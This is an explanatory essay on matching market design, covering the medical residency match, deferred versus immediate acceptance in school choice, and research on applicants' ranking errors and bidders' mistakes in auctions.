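Every hospital would have preferred to appoint late, but each gained by appointing slightly earlier than the others. Roth describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Medical schools had nothing to gain from early offers, and in 1945 they stopped offers from moving earlier by agreeing not to release grades or references before a set date.

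The next problem was how long students could take to answer. A student who had an offer from her third choice and was on the waiting list at her second wanted to delay as long as possible. If she then declined the offer, the hospital's other candidates might already have gone elsewhere. In 1945 hospitals gave students ten days. In 1949 the medical colleges proposed twelve hours, from just after midnight until noon, and the American Hospital Association rejected even that as too long. The rules for 1950 allowed twelve hours and barred students and hospitals from telephoning each other until the time was up.

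Hospitals and students then agreed to send rankings to a central office, which tested an algorithm in a trial run. The algorithm first matched students and hospitals that had ranked each other first. It then matched students with their first choice if that hospital had put them in its second group, and so on down the lists. Students objected that anyone who ranked a popular hospital first and didn't get in might find her second choice already full, even if that hospital had ranked her first.

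The organisers replaced the algorithm before the first real match, for posts starting in 1952. That match had 10,414 posts for 5,681 students, and 84 per cent of the students got their first choice. Taking part was voluntary, but more than 95 per cent of eligible students and hospitals joined in the early years.

### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley worked out the theory of such markets in 1962. A matching is stable if no applicant and institution would both rather have each other than what they were assigned, and nobody has a partner they consider worse than none. Gale and Shapley's algorithm, deferred acceptance, always finds a stable matching in a simple market. They didn't know that doctors had already been using an equivalent algorithm for ten years. Roth showed that the doctors' algorithm produced the same results as the version of deferred acceptance in which hospitals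 propose.

Economists now match both doctors and schoolchildren using the version in which applicants propose. Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and C will take anyone.

| Student | Ranking | School | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | A, B, C | B | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | B, A, C | C | any |

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. School A holds student 1's application and rejects student 2. School B holds student 3's application.
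2. Student 2 applies to B, which prefers her to student 3 and so rejects student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1.
4. Student 3 applies to C, which has a free seat. Nobody has another application to make, so each school admits the student it is holding.

Student 1 gets A, student 2 gets B and student 3 gets C. Student 2 would prefer A, but A prefers student 1. Student 3 would prefer either of the other schools, but both have someone they rank higher. The same reasoning works for any number of students. If a student prefers another school to her own, she has already applied there, and that school rejected her for someone it preferred. Schools only replace an applicant with one they rank higher, so they never end up with a student they rank below one they rejected.

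Student 2 loses nothing by trying A first, because B has accepted student 3 only provisionally. When applicants make the proposals, honest ranking is a dominant strategy for them, and each gets the best place they could have in any stable matching. If the institutions propose instead, each applicant gets the worst such place.

No stable mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. Suppose two students are matched with two schools, A and B. Student 1 prefers A and student 2 prefers B, but A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1. Two matchings are stable. One gives both students their first choice, and the other gives both schools theirs. If everyone is honest, a stable mechanism must choose one of these matchings.

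If the mechanism favours the students, A can claim that it would rather leave its seat empty than take student 1. The only matching that is stable for the reported preferences then gives A student 2, whom it prefers. If the mechanism favours the schools, student 1 can do the same by listing only A. Misreporting by schools matters less for state schools, since laws or administrative rules usually set their priorities and only families choose a strategy. Hospitals do choose their rankings, and Roth showed that no stable mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy for hospitals with more than one post, even if hospitals propose.

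### Do stable systems last longer?

A matching is unstable if some doctor and hospital prefer each other to the matches the clearinghouse gives them. Such pairs have a reason to make their own deal, so theory predicts that people will desert a system that produces unstable matchings. Roth and Peranson (1999) write in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* that perhaps the most important empirical finding about these systems is that the successful ones mostly produce stable matchings.

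Much of the evidence comes from Britain, where early offers also became a problem in the 1960s. Several regions set up their own clearinghouses with different algorithms. Roth compared these clearinghouses in 1991. The stable systems in Edinburgh and Cardiff lasted, while Newcastle, Birmingham and Sheffield abandoned their unstable ones, as Edinburgh had done with an earlier scheme.

Newcastle's rule, like the American trial run, gave priority to pairs that ranked each other highly. It multiplied the two ranks and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A doctor and a hospital that ranked each other fourth (a product of 16) came after a pair in which the hospital ranked the doctor first and the doctor ranked the hospital fifteenth (a product of 15). Doctors and hospitals found it safer to agree in advance to list each other first, which brought back the early deals that the scheme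 was supposed to prevent.

Two unstable systems survived, at Cambridge and at the London Hospital. These were the smallest markets, and Roth suggested that people there knew each other well enough for social pressure to discourage private deals. Stable systems can also fail. The American gastroenterology match used a stable algorithm but collapsed in the late 1990s, after a year in which unexpectedly few doctors applied.

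Eight British schemes are a small sample, and they differed in more than their algorithms. John Kagel and Roth therefore ran a laboratory experiment, published in 2000, in which paid subjects played firms and workers. Subjects could match early at a cost or wait for the final period, when there was too little time for everyone to make and answer offers. They soon learned to match early. Kagel and Roth then introduced a clearinghouse for the final period, using deferred acceptance in some groups and Newcastle's rule in others. Early matching declined under deferred acceptance but persisted under Newcastle's rule. Since only the algorithm differed, this is good evidence that the choice of algorithm can determine whether early matching declines, although laboratory subjects don't have the professional reputations that may have helped Cambridge's scheme survive.

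### Couples and the redesign of 1998

The American system began losing participants in the 1970s, partly because more medical students were marrying each other. Until 1983 couples had to submit separate lists and say whose should come first, and they could not rank pairs of jobs. Many couples arranged jobs outside the match instead, as the theory predicts when a system is unstable for them.

Letting couples rank pairs of jobs helped, but it meant that a stable matching was no longer guaranteed to exist. Suppose a Denver hospital rejects Cora to hold Ada's application, while Ada's husband Ben has a provisional place at another Denver hospital. Ben then loses his place to a stronger applicant. The couple's next choice is a pair of jobs in Chicago, so Ada withdraws too, and the first hospital now has an opening it would have given to Cora. Roth gives an example with two couples and four hospitals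 in which all 24 possible assignments are unstable.

By 1995 many students also believed that the algorithm favoured hospitals and that they could gain by ranking strategically. The board of the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, commissioned a new algorithm from Roth, who worked on it with Elliott Peranson. Applicants now make the proposals. The computer adds them one at a time, single applicants first and then couples. When a member of a couple gives up a place, the computer looks for anyone who would prefer that place and whom the hospital would also prefer, and lets them apply again. In theory this process could loop forever, but in tests on past rankings it always found a stable matching. The NRMP first used the new algorithm in March 1998.

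Roth and Peranson found that the change would affect few applicants. Of the 22,937 who submitted rankings in 1995, only 14 would have received a different job, and all 14 would have preferred it. In some other years, a few applicants would have done worse because of complications such as couples applying together. Student groups still pushed hard for the change, since a different job could mean living in Seattle instead of Miami.

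The old algorithm also gave few applicants a chance to gain by misreporting their preferences. When hospitals propose, an applicant may gain by leaving her less-preferred hospitals off her list. A hospital she refuses makes an offer to someone else, who may then give up a place elsewhere, and this chain of moves may end with a better offer for her. In the five years Roth and Peranson studied, they found at most 22 applicants a year who could have gained this way under the old algorithm, and at most 9 under the new one. Those applicants would also have needed to know a great deal about other people's rankings, and cutting a list one place too short would have left them without a job.

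The main reason is that applicants interview at only a few hospitals. With short lists, a chain of moves usually ends with someone who had no job, and never gets back to the person who started it. In simulations with random preferences and 1,000 applicants who each ranked every job, more than 90 per cent got a different job depending on which side proposed. When over 10,000 applicants each ranked 15 jobs, fewer than 0.1 per cent did. The simulated rankings were all honest, so short lists can leave little to gain from manipulation even when applicants haven't already manipulated their rankings, as they might have in the real data.

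This result does not carry over to every large market. Hungarian students can attend the same college on different financial terms, and those terms matter more to some students than to others. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (2025) finds that many matchings are stable there. A stable matching that did not award funding by merit would place 1.9 per cent more applicants than any stable matching that did.

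### What interviews hide

In 2020, 46 per cent of new graduates of American MD programmes got the job at the top of their list, and 71 per cent got one of their top three. These figures are surprising because surveys suggest that doctors want many of the same jobs. If 100 doctors and 100 hospitals all agreed on how to rank each other, only one doctor would get their first choice.

*Top of the Batch* (Echenique, González and colleagues, 2021) argues that interviews explain much of the difference, because doctors rank only the hospitals that interviewed them. Suppose four doctors all rank hospitals A, B, C and D in that order, the hospitals all rank the doctors in the same order, and each doctor and hospital has time for two interviews. The two strongest doctors interview at A and B, and the other two at C and D. The third-best doctor ranks C first and gets it, so she counts as getting her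 first choice, although she would have preferred A or B. Two of the four doctors get their "first choice", but only one would have if all had ranked every hospital.

Echenique and colleagues ran simulations on the scale of the real match. With interviews, about half of the doctors got the job at the top of their list for almost any mix of shared and individual tastes. Without interviews, the share was that high only if doctors had almost no tastes in common. Interviews also left nearly every doctor with only one possible stable job, as in Roth and Peranson's data. The model assumes that doctors and hospitals don't choose interviews strategically, so it can't show exactly how much of the 46 per cent is due to interviews. But the results are a strong reason not to treat that figure as a measure of how satisfied doctors are.

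Interviews can also make the final result unstable. In another of their examples, a hospital interviews two doctors who both end up in jobs they like better, so its post stays empty. A third doctor, who liked that hospital best, takes a job elsewhere. The algorithm can't correct this because she and the hospital never ranked each other.

Online systems have made it easy to apply to many hospitals, which now receive more applications than they can easily handle. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, points out that the match was created to relieve congestion in making and answering offers, and that congestion has now moved to the application stage before it. Disputes have followed. In July 2026 the software company Thalamus sued a competitor over the market for residency applications, and a doctor has accused the Association of American Medical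 Colleges of monopolising that market.

### The match in 2026

The match of March 2026 was the largest yet. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Match Day 2026* (2026), hospitals offered 44,344 positions, and 48,050 applicants submitted rankings. The algorithm filled about 93 per cent of the positions and gave nearly 80 per cent of those applicants a first-year post.

The main threat to the system is now political. Doctors have to accept the job the match gives them and can't use rival offers to negotiate. A group of residents sued in 2002, alleging that the arrangement kept pay low, and in 2004 Congress exempted the match from antitrust law. Perleoni reports in *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption* that critics at a May 2025 hearing said the match limits residents' wages and mobility, while others warned of disorder without it. The NRMP (2025) replied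 that the hearing rested on "significant misunderstandings".

*Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report published in March, calls the match a hiring monopoly that harms doctors and patients. Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill on 16 April (U.S. Senate, *To amend the Pension Funding Equity Act of 2004*, 2026), and the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee. The bill would repeal the match's antitrust exemption and hold it to the same antitrust rules as other hiring systems, according to *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act*, published by Lee's office.

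The algorithm does not set salaries. Hospitals fixed interns' pay in advance even before the match existed, and in 2003 Muriel Niederle and Roth found that specialist training posts paid about the same in fields with and without a match. This makes it doubtful that abolishing the match would raise pay by much, but it doesn't settle the question, because fields without a match may copy the pay scales of fields with one.

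### Why Boston changed its school rule

Until 2005 Boston assigned school places by immediate acceptance. Students apply to their first choice, as in deferred acceptance, but each school's admissions are final immediately. In the example with schools A, B and C, student 1 takes A in the first round and student 3 takes B. Student 2 then applies to B, where she has the highest priority, but it is already full, so she goes to C. If she had ranked B first, she would have been admitted there.

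Some parents understood this well. The West Zone Parents Group met to discuss which schools had fewer applicants than places, and advised parents to list a safe choice early. Other families seem not to have known. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that about a fifth of students in one year listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, although the second was likely to be full before they were considered for it. More than a quarter of these students got none of the schools they listed.

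In July 2005 Boston voted to adopt deferred acceptance. Thomas Payzant, the school superintendent, argued that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all (quoted in Featherstone and Niederle, 2016, *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*). At a public hearing, a leader of the parents' group had asked the city to keep the old algorithm and give parents better advice.

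Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez explained in 2008 why such a group might oppose the change. They modelled a city where some families always rank schools honestly and others choose their best strategy. Honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school they don't rank first. In the equilibrium that is best for strategic families, they all do at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Some honest families also do better under the old rule. Student 3, for example, ranks honestly and gets B only because student 2 is also honest.

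Boston changed its old rule because officials decided it was unfair, not because it collapsed as Newcastle's did. Families can't usually sign a contract with a state school two years early, which may be why cities can keep an unstable rule for a long time.

### The missing first choices

Officials often like immediate acceptance because it gives many families the school they list first. Ortega (2025), in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, examines what happens to this advantage when families strategise. In his model there are as many schools as students, each school has one seat, and preferences and priorities are random. If all students rank schools honestly, on average about 37 per cent of schools are nobody's first choice. The other 63 per cent each admit one student in the first round, so about 63 per cent of students get their first choice.

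When everyone knows all the preferences and priorities, the equilibrium outcomes of immediate acceptance are exactly the stable matchings. In the example, if student 2 ranks B first, immediate acceptance produces the same assignment as deferred acceptance, and the number of students who get their true first choice drops from two to one.

When students propose, deferred acceptance gives each student at least as good a school as any other stable matching would. In the random model with n students, each school receives about log n applications under deferred acceptance, so the chance that a student's first choice prefers her to its other applicants is about 1 in log n. This chance is about one in seven for 1,000 students and tends to zero as the market grows. With that many students, the average student gets about her seventh choice in the best equilibrium, as she would under honest ranking,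 but about her 145th in the worst.

These numbers show how misleading it can be to judge immediate acceptance by the rankings families submit. The numbers can't be used to predict results in a city, because families there have similar tastes, schools have many seats, and nobody knows everyone else's preferences.

### Can strategic ranking be useful?

That last assumption matters for the main argument in favour of immediate acceptance. If families don't know how they will do in the lottery for places, the rule lets them show how strongly they prefer one school to another. Suppose all three students rank the schools A, B, C, and a lottery decides priority. Their values for the schools are as follows.

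| Student | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, each student has a one-in-three chance of each school. Students 1 and 2 get an average value of 4, and student 3 gets 6. Under immediate acceptance, student 3's best choice is to rank B first, which guarantees her a place there and a value of 8. Students 1 and 2 each have an even chance of A and otherwise go to C, so they average 5. All three are better off because student 3 no longer competes for a school she only slightly prefers. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in 2011.

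The gain depends on families finding the equilibrium. Featherstone and Niederle tested this in the laboratory with three strong students and two average ones. The Gold school had two seats, and Silver and Bronze had one each. Gold was worth 100 to every student, Silver 67 and Bronze 25, and every school gave strong students priority.

Under immediate acceptance, the average students should rank Silver first instead of Gold. The strong students should rank Gold first and Bronze second, since Silver will be gone by the second round. This gives them a two-in-three chance of 100 and a one-in-three chance of 25, for an average of 75, compared with a certain 67 from Silver. Subjects played repeatedly and saw the results, but they did not reach this equilibrium, and their choices were usually far from the best reply.

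In another version, preferences varied more and honest ranking was an equilibrium under immediate acceptance. Subjects then ranked honestly about as often as under deferred acceptance and got better results. So immediate acceptance can work well without strategic skill, but only if the organisers know enough about preferences to be sure that honest ranking serves families best.

Parents also have to estimate their chances at each school, and they often get them wrong. Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed families in New Haven, Connecticut, which used a rule similar to immediate acceptance. In a 2020 study, they found that parents' beliefs about their chances of admission differed considerably from the real chances, and that these mistaken beliefs helped predict how parents ranked schools.

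Kapor and colleagues then used the survey to estimate how much families valued each school and simulated a switch to deferred acceptance. Families would have been better off on average, provided they ranked schools honestly, which applicants don't always do even when it is their best strategy. When they instead assumed that parents knew their true chances, as equilibrium models usually do, they found from the same data that families would have done better under the old rule.

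## Do applicants rank honestly when honesty is their best strategy?

Under deferred acceptance, an applicant can't get a better place by ranking dishonestly. Researchers usually can't check whether applicants rank honestly, because they see the submitted lists but not the preferences behind them. For example, Ada may rank her local college above a famous university because she wants to live at home, or because she wrongly believes she has to put a realistic choice first.

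Some admissions systems offer a way around this problem because they list the same course twice, once with funding and once without. An applicant can rank course A with a scholarship first, then course B, then course A without a scholarship. Almost nobody would rather pay for a course than take the same course for free, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded version higher, or lists only that version, has made a dominated choice. She gains nothing by it and may lose funding she qualifies for.

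### Psychology students in Israel

Israel introduced deferred acceptance for graduate psychology programmes in 2014. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, two of whom had proposed the new system, studied its first two years in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*. The organisers had tried hard to make honest ranking easy. Every email and letter advised applicants to rank honestly. Lists could be any length, and a warning appeared if someone listed only some versions of a programme. The scholarships were prestigious and had no conditions, and the departments never saw the lists.

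Over the two years, 704 lists included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. Saving a little effort might explain the omissions, but not the 73 lists that included both places and ranked the unfunded one higher.

A dislike of scholarships doesn't explain the pattern either. Hassidim and colleagues looked at 289 lists that included several programmes of this kind. In 24 of them, the applicant favoured the funded place at one programme but not at another.

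Applicants whom no programme was willing to accept were twice as likely to make these errors. In a telephone survey after the 2015 match, applicants mostly explained their errors by saying that their chances were slim or that they had wanted to improve their chances. Only 29 of the 53 respondents who had made such an error admitted it, so surveys probably understate the problem. The lists also understate it, because 59 of the 292 people surveyed said they had moved some programme up or down from its true position, but only 18 of these had made a funding error that researchers could detect.

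### Tuition waivers in Hungary

Hungary uses a version of deferred acceptance to assign about 100,000 college applicants a year. The application fee depends on the number of programmes listed, so adding the funded version of a programme already on the list costs nothing. In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found that 11 per cent of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent of these choices changed the outcome, at an average cost of $6,600. The average loss across all of these choices, whether or not they changed the outcome, was about $800 to $1,200.

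These errors were more common among applicants with weaker academic records, who were less likely to win a waiver. They were also more common among applicants from richer families, other things being equal, according to an earlier draft by Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*.

A sudden policy change helped show why applicants made these errors. In 2012 the government cut the number of funded places in business and economics from 4,900 to 250, and made smaller cuts in law and social sciences. Errors in applications to these fields more than quadrupled, while other fields served as a comparison. Shorrer and Sóvágó also compared programmes on the same applicant's list and found more errors where waivers were harder to get. Low ability can't be the whole explanation, because the same applicant may handle one programme correctly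 and another incorrectly. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024) confirms that tougher competition for waivers leads to more of these errors.

The 2012 reform also required students with tuition waivers to work in Hungary for some years after graduating or repay the money. Some applicants may have preferred paying tuition to accepting this condition, but they could still apply for a funded place without risk, because anyone who won one could decline the funding and still be admitted (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2017 draft).

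One applicant's error can benefit another. Suppose Ada qualifies for a waiver but lists only the unfunded version of her course. She gets in and pays tuition, and her waiver goes to Ben, whose score is slightly lower. If Ben listed only funded places, as many poorer applicants do, he might not have gone to college without Ada's error. In Hungary, costly errors therefore increased the number of students admitted and moved waivers from richer applicants to poorer ones.

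### American medical students

Researchers have relied on surveys and experiments to study the American residency match because it has no pairs of funded and unfunded jobs. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools after they submitted their lists for the 2012 match but before they knew the results. About 17 per cent said their list did not show their true preferences.

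However, only 5 per cent said they had ranked strategically. Another 11 per cent gave other reasons, often a partner or a preferred location. A doctor who ranks a Boston hospital first because her husband works there is ranking honestly in the economist's sense, even if she would choose Seattle on professional grounds alone. The 5 per cent is therefore better evidence of error than the 17 per cent, although some students may have ranked strategically without admitting it.

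*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) avoided this ambiguity by paying students according to their results. Just after the deadline for the 2017 match, 1,714 medical students ranked five imaginary hospitals. A place at the best one earned a $50 gift card, and places at the others earned $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. Each student received a random test score that influenced how the hospitals ranked them, and the experiment used the same algorithm as the real match. The best strategy was to list all five hospitals from the highest payment to the lowest, but 23.3 per cent of students did not. Most of them put the hospitals in a different order, and the rest kept the order but left some out.

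Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Part of this gap arises because students with low test scores, who earned less anyway, misreported more often. The misreporting rate was 28.6 per cent in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0 per cent in the second-highest. Since the scores were random, this difference shows that a weak position makes people more likely to misreport. Students who did worse on a separate reasoning test also misreported more often. High scorers lost the most by misreporting, because they had a good chance of the $50 place.

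A short online task is very different from choosing a job, so the 23 per cent figure is not an estimate of errors in the real match. But students who said they had misreported in the real match were more likely to misreport in the experiment (33.0 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent of the others).

When a student misreports her preferences and misses a place she could have had, another student may get it. Rees-Jones and Skowronek conclude that errors in the experiment favoured students who had received good advice and overconfident students, who ranked honestly more often. The rate of misreporting was eight percentage points higher among women than among men, so men benefited on average.

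### Promises to rank a hospital first

Some doctors may have a good reason to rank dishonestly. Suppose a hospital tells Cora that it will take her if she promises to rank it first. If the hospital then ranks her high enough, the algorithm is certain to match them unless she breaks her promise. The hospital will know if she does, and her reputation may suffer. The American match forbids such deals. The Japanese match doesn't explicitly forbid them, and in a 2019 survey 63 per cent of its applicants said interviewers had asked how they would rank hospitals.

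In *A conditional match rate anomaly and ranking pressure in residency matching programs*, Ando and Kitahara (2025) tried to measure this pressure from published match results. In the United States, about 50 per cent of applicants get the first hospital on their list. Of those who don't, only about 30 per cent get their second choice, and the rate is similar for the third and fourth choices among applicants who missed all their higher ones. In Japan the rate falls from about 70 to 50 per cent.

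Pressure could explain the drop. In Ando and Kitahara's model, each hospital is willing to accept an applicant with probability a, and each willing hospital successfully demands first place with probability e. An applicant who faces several demands gives first place to the hospital she likes best among them. If her first-listed hospital rejects her, no willing hospital can have made a demand. Her chance at each later hospital is then

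(a − ae) / (1 − ae),

which is below a and is the same all the way down the list. The American figures imply that a is about 0.32 and e about 0.10. For Japan, e is about 0.27. On average, pressure costs American applicants 0.77 places on their true list and Japanese applicants 0.21.

The American estimate looks too high. The model implies that about a quarter of applicants would list a hospital other than their favourite first because of pressure. In Rees-Jones's survey, only 16 students (3 per cent) said that a programme had offered to rank them higher if they ranked it higher, and three of those had misreported. Surveys may miss much of this behaviour, but the gap is very large.

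The drop after the first choice could also have other explanations. The model treats all applicants as identical, but those rejected by their first choice are probably weaker on average. Applicants who wrongly list a safe hospital first would also raise the success rate of first choices. Ando and Kitahara acknowledge that an unusual match between doctors' and hospitals' preferences could produce the pattern, but think this unlikely in two countries.

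They propose that the match randomly swap some applicants' first and second choices, so that hospitals could no longer be sure an applicant had broken a promise. They calculate that the swaps would set applicants back by only about 0.05 places in the United States and 0.09 in Japan, much less than the pressure does. But the American match would have to swap the top two choices on about 46 per cent of lists to give a doctor who kept her word a 15 per cent chance of appearing to have broken it. Doctors might find so many swaps hard to accept.

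### How many errors are costly?

The clearest evidence that many errors are harmless comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where applicants in 2007 could rank up to 12 courses. Many courses were offered at both a full fee of about 17,000 Australian dollars a year and a subsidised fee of about 7,000. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, looked at applicants who had space left on their lists. Of the 2,915 who listed a full-fee course that also had a subsidised version, 1,009 (35 per cent) left out the subsidised version of at least one such course.

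Artemov and colleagues then added the missing courses to each person's list and checked whether the applicant would have received a different place. The error mattered for only 14 applicants if they would have ranked the cheaper version just above the expensive one, but for as many as 201 if they would have ranked it first.

| Admissions system | How common the error was | Share of errors that changed the outcome |
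|---|---|---|
| Israel | 19% of lists that could reveal it, 7% of all lists | 2–8% |
| Victoria | 35% of lists that could reveal it, 3.6% of all lists with space left | 1–20% |
| Hungary | 11% of applicants | 12–19% |

Applicants in Victoria also seem to have been more careful when an error could hurt them. They could revise their lists over time, including after they received their exam results. As they did so, more of them left out cheaper courses, but fewer were hurt by doing so. Applicants with better results than expected made fewer harmful errors, even though they could now get into more courses.

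Weaker students made more errors, but not more harmful ones. In Victoria, the chance of a harmful error rose with an applicant's exam score, because a strong applicant qualifies for more of the courses she leaves off her list. Likewise, in the American experiment, errors were most common among low scorers but hurt high scorers most.

Errors in Israel did little harm overall, but this is weaker evidence about applicants' judgement, because the system awarded only 60 funded places in two years and most applicants could not have won one whatever they listed. Of the 130 people who made an error, only 3 to 10 lost funding because of it, but that is equivalent to about 5% to 17% of the scholarships.

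The strongest evidence that errors matter comes from Hungary. Applicants there were probably right in most cases that they had little chance of a waiver, but they were wrong often enough to lose substantial sums, and they could have tried for one without losing anything. All these figures cover only errors that involve funding. An applicant who ranks a safe course above her favourite may lose more, but her list looks the same as an honest one.

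### Skipping the impossible

In many systems, applicants know their exam scores and can look up the lowest score each school accepted in the past. A student with a score of 60 may see no point in listing a school that has never taken anyone below 80. Fack, Grenet and He (2017), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skipping the impossible". Leaving the school out makes her list incomplete, but it doesn't change where she goes if she is right about her chances.

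Fack and colleagues studied 1,590 students applying to 11 high schools in southern Paris. They estimated students' preferences in two ways. One assumed that students ranked honestly, apart from leaving out schools they liked less than the ones they listed. The other assumed only that the matching was stable, meaning here that each student got her favourite among the schools whose cut-off score she met. If students had ranked honestly, both methods should have given similar results. The results differed enough that they rejected the assumption of honest ranking. The data were consistent with stability, though this doesn't prove that the matching was stable.

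Some omissions in Paris may not have been dominated choices, because students could list only eight schools. A student who liked all 11 had to leave out three, and it made sense to drop those least likely to admit her.

Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, give a theoretical reason to expect stable results even when many applicants make mistakes. They assume that applicants may rank dishonestly as long as the expected loss from doing so becomes negligible in a large enough market. Nearly everyone may then submit a dishonest list, but the share of applicants who get their favourite of the colleges within reach still approaches 100 per cent. The results are almost the same as if everyone had been honest.

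A ranking error that doesn't harm the applicant who makes it can still affect others. Suppose three students apply to three schools with one place each, and one of the schools, C, will take anyone.

| Student | Ranking | School | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | B, A, C | A | Ada, Cora, Ben |
| Ben | A, B, C | B | Ben, Cora, Ada |
| Cora | A, B, C | C | any |

If all three are honest, Cora displaces Ben at A, Ben then displaces Ada at B, and Ada displaces Cora at A. Cora ends up at C, and neither Ada nor Ben gets their first choice. If Cora expects this and lists only C, she still gets C, but Ada and Ben now get their first choices, B and A. The matching is no longer stable, because Cora prefers A to C and A ranks her above Ben.

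Artemov and colleagues show that copying this example many times doesn't remove the problem. Their result holds if scores and preferences vary enough, every applicant has at least some chance of ranking honestly, and colleges rank applicants by scores that the applicants know in advance. When a school uses a lottery to choose between applicants, as in New York, even a popular school may be within reach, so an applicant can lose out by leaving it off the list.

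The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that costly errors are rare. In support, Artemov and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Hungarian study, in which 4 to 9 per cent of errors changed the outcome. The figures in the published version are two to three times as high. Stability therefore looks like a good approximation for most applicants, but not for the minority who lost something valuable.

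### What can researchers learn from rankings?

Researchers and school officials could learn from honest rankings which schools people want. Suppose Ada likes school A best but lists only B and C because she can't get into A. A researcher who assumes her list is honest will conclude that she prefers both to A. If many students leave out schools they can't get into, the most selective schools will look less popular than they are. Fack and colleagues found this bias in Paris.

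A researcher who assumes stability instead draws no conclusion about A. If Ada qualified for both B and C and went to B, he infers only that she prefers B to C. This method uses less information, so its estimates are less precise, but harmless omissions don't distort them.

The choice of method matters most when researchers want to predict the effects of a reform. A policy that gives poorer students priority may bring school A within Ada's reach, and she would then probably list it. Artemov and colleagues simulated such a change. The predicted place was wrong for 40 per cent of applicants when they assumed that everyone would submit the same list as before. The error fell to 25 per cent when they estimated preferences by taking lists at face value, and to 4.5 per cent when they assumed stability instead. The simulated applicants skipped schools that were out of reach, so the test favours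 the stability method, which was designed for such behaviour. Roth and Peranson also kept lists fixed when they compared algorithms for the residency match, but the bias there was probably smaller because the hospitals' priorities did not change.

Many researchers still treat submitted rankings as applicants' true preferences. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the field, this practice lacks a solid theoretical basis because it assumes that the number of schools people list is unrelated to their preferences. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* considers it clearly established that applicants make basic errors, but finds that most researchers in the field don't yet treat these errors as central to their work.

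Cities that use rankings to plan their schools face the same problem. Children often have priority at their local school, so a family may leave a popular school across town off its list, expecting local children to fill the places. Shorrer and Sóvágó note that an official who treats such lists as families' true preferences will overestimate how much families care about living close to school.

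## Why do people miss a best strategy, and do simpler rules help?

Admissions data show that some applicants give up free funding, but not why. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each prize is worth to each subject and can change one rule at a time, which makes mistakes and their causes easier to identify.

### Overbidding in sealed auctions

In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin had subjects bid 30 times for a prize with a different cash value for each bidder, who knew their own value. Some subjects took part in sealed second-price auctions. Others watched a price rise and chose when to quit, and the last bidder left won at the price where the previous one had quit. In theory the two auctions are equivalent, and if everyone bids honestly the price equals the second-highest value. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) reports that the price matched this prediction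 in 76 per cent of the rising auctions but in at most 20 per cent of the sealed ones. Prices in the sealed auctions were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds.

The usual mistake in the sealed auction is to bid too much. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ada and she bids 12, reasoning that this improves her chances and that she will pay less than her bid. Both points are true, but the extra 2 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her.

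People learn little from experience here because the mistake seldom costs them money. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, Ada overpays in only one auction in ten, and then by an average of 1.

### The winner's curse

Bidders can lose much more when an item has a common value. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million to whoever wins it, and geologists working for Ada, Ben and Cora estimate its value at $70 million, $100 million and $130 million. The estimates are right on average, but if all three bid $10 million below their estimates to leave room for profit, Cora wins at $120 million and loses $20 million.

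Cora should have asked what the field would be worth if her estimate were the highest of the three. With more rivals, the highest estimate is likely to be further above the true value, so she would need to allow for a larger error.

Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971 to explain the industry's poor returns in the Gulf of Mexico. In a 1969 sale of leases in northern Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. That gap shows how much companies disagreed about the leases' value, but not that the winners overpaid.

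Later studies of oil leases had mixed results. Walter Mead and colleagues calculated in 1983 that companies lost an average of about $192,000 on each of 1,223 Gulf leases, after discounting future income at 12.5 per cent a year. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau used a lower discount rate and found profits. Hendricks and Porter then studied tracts next to known deposits, where the company that owned the neighbouring tract knew more than its rivals. These neighbours made large profits, while the other bidders roughly broke even, as equilibrium theory predicts for less informed bidders who allow for the winner's curse.

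The laboratory evidence is clearer. In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar items, each worth $8, to classes of business students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Kagel and Levin found in 1986 that experienced subjects made money in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven.

### What would winning imply?

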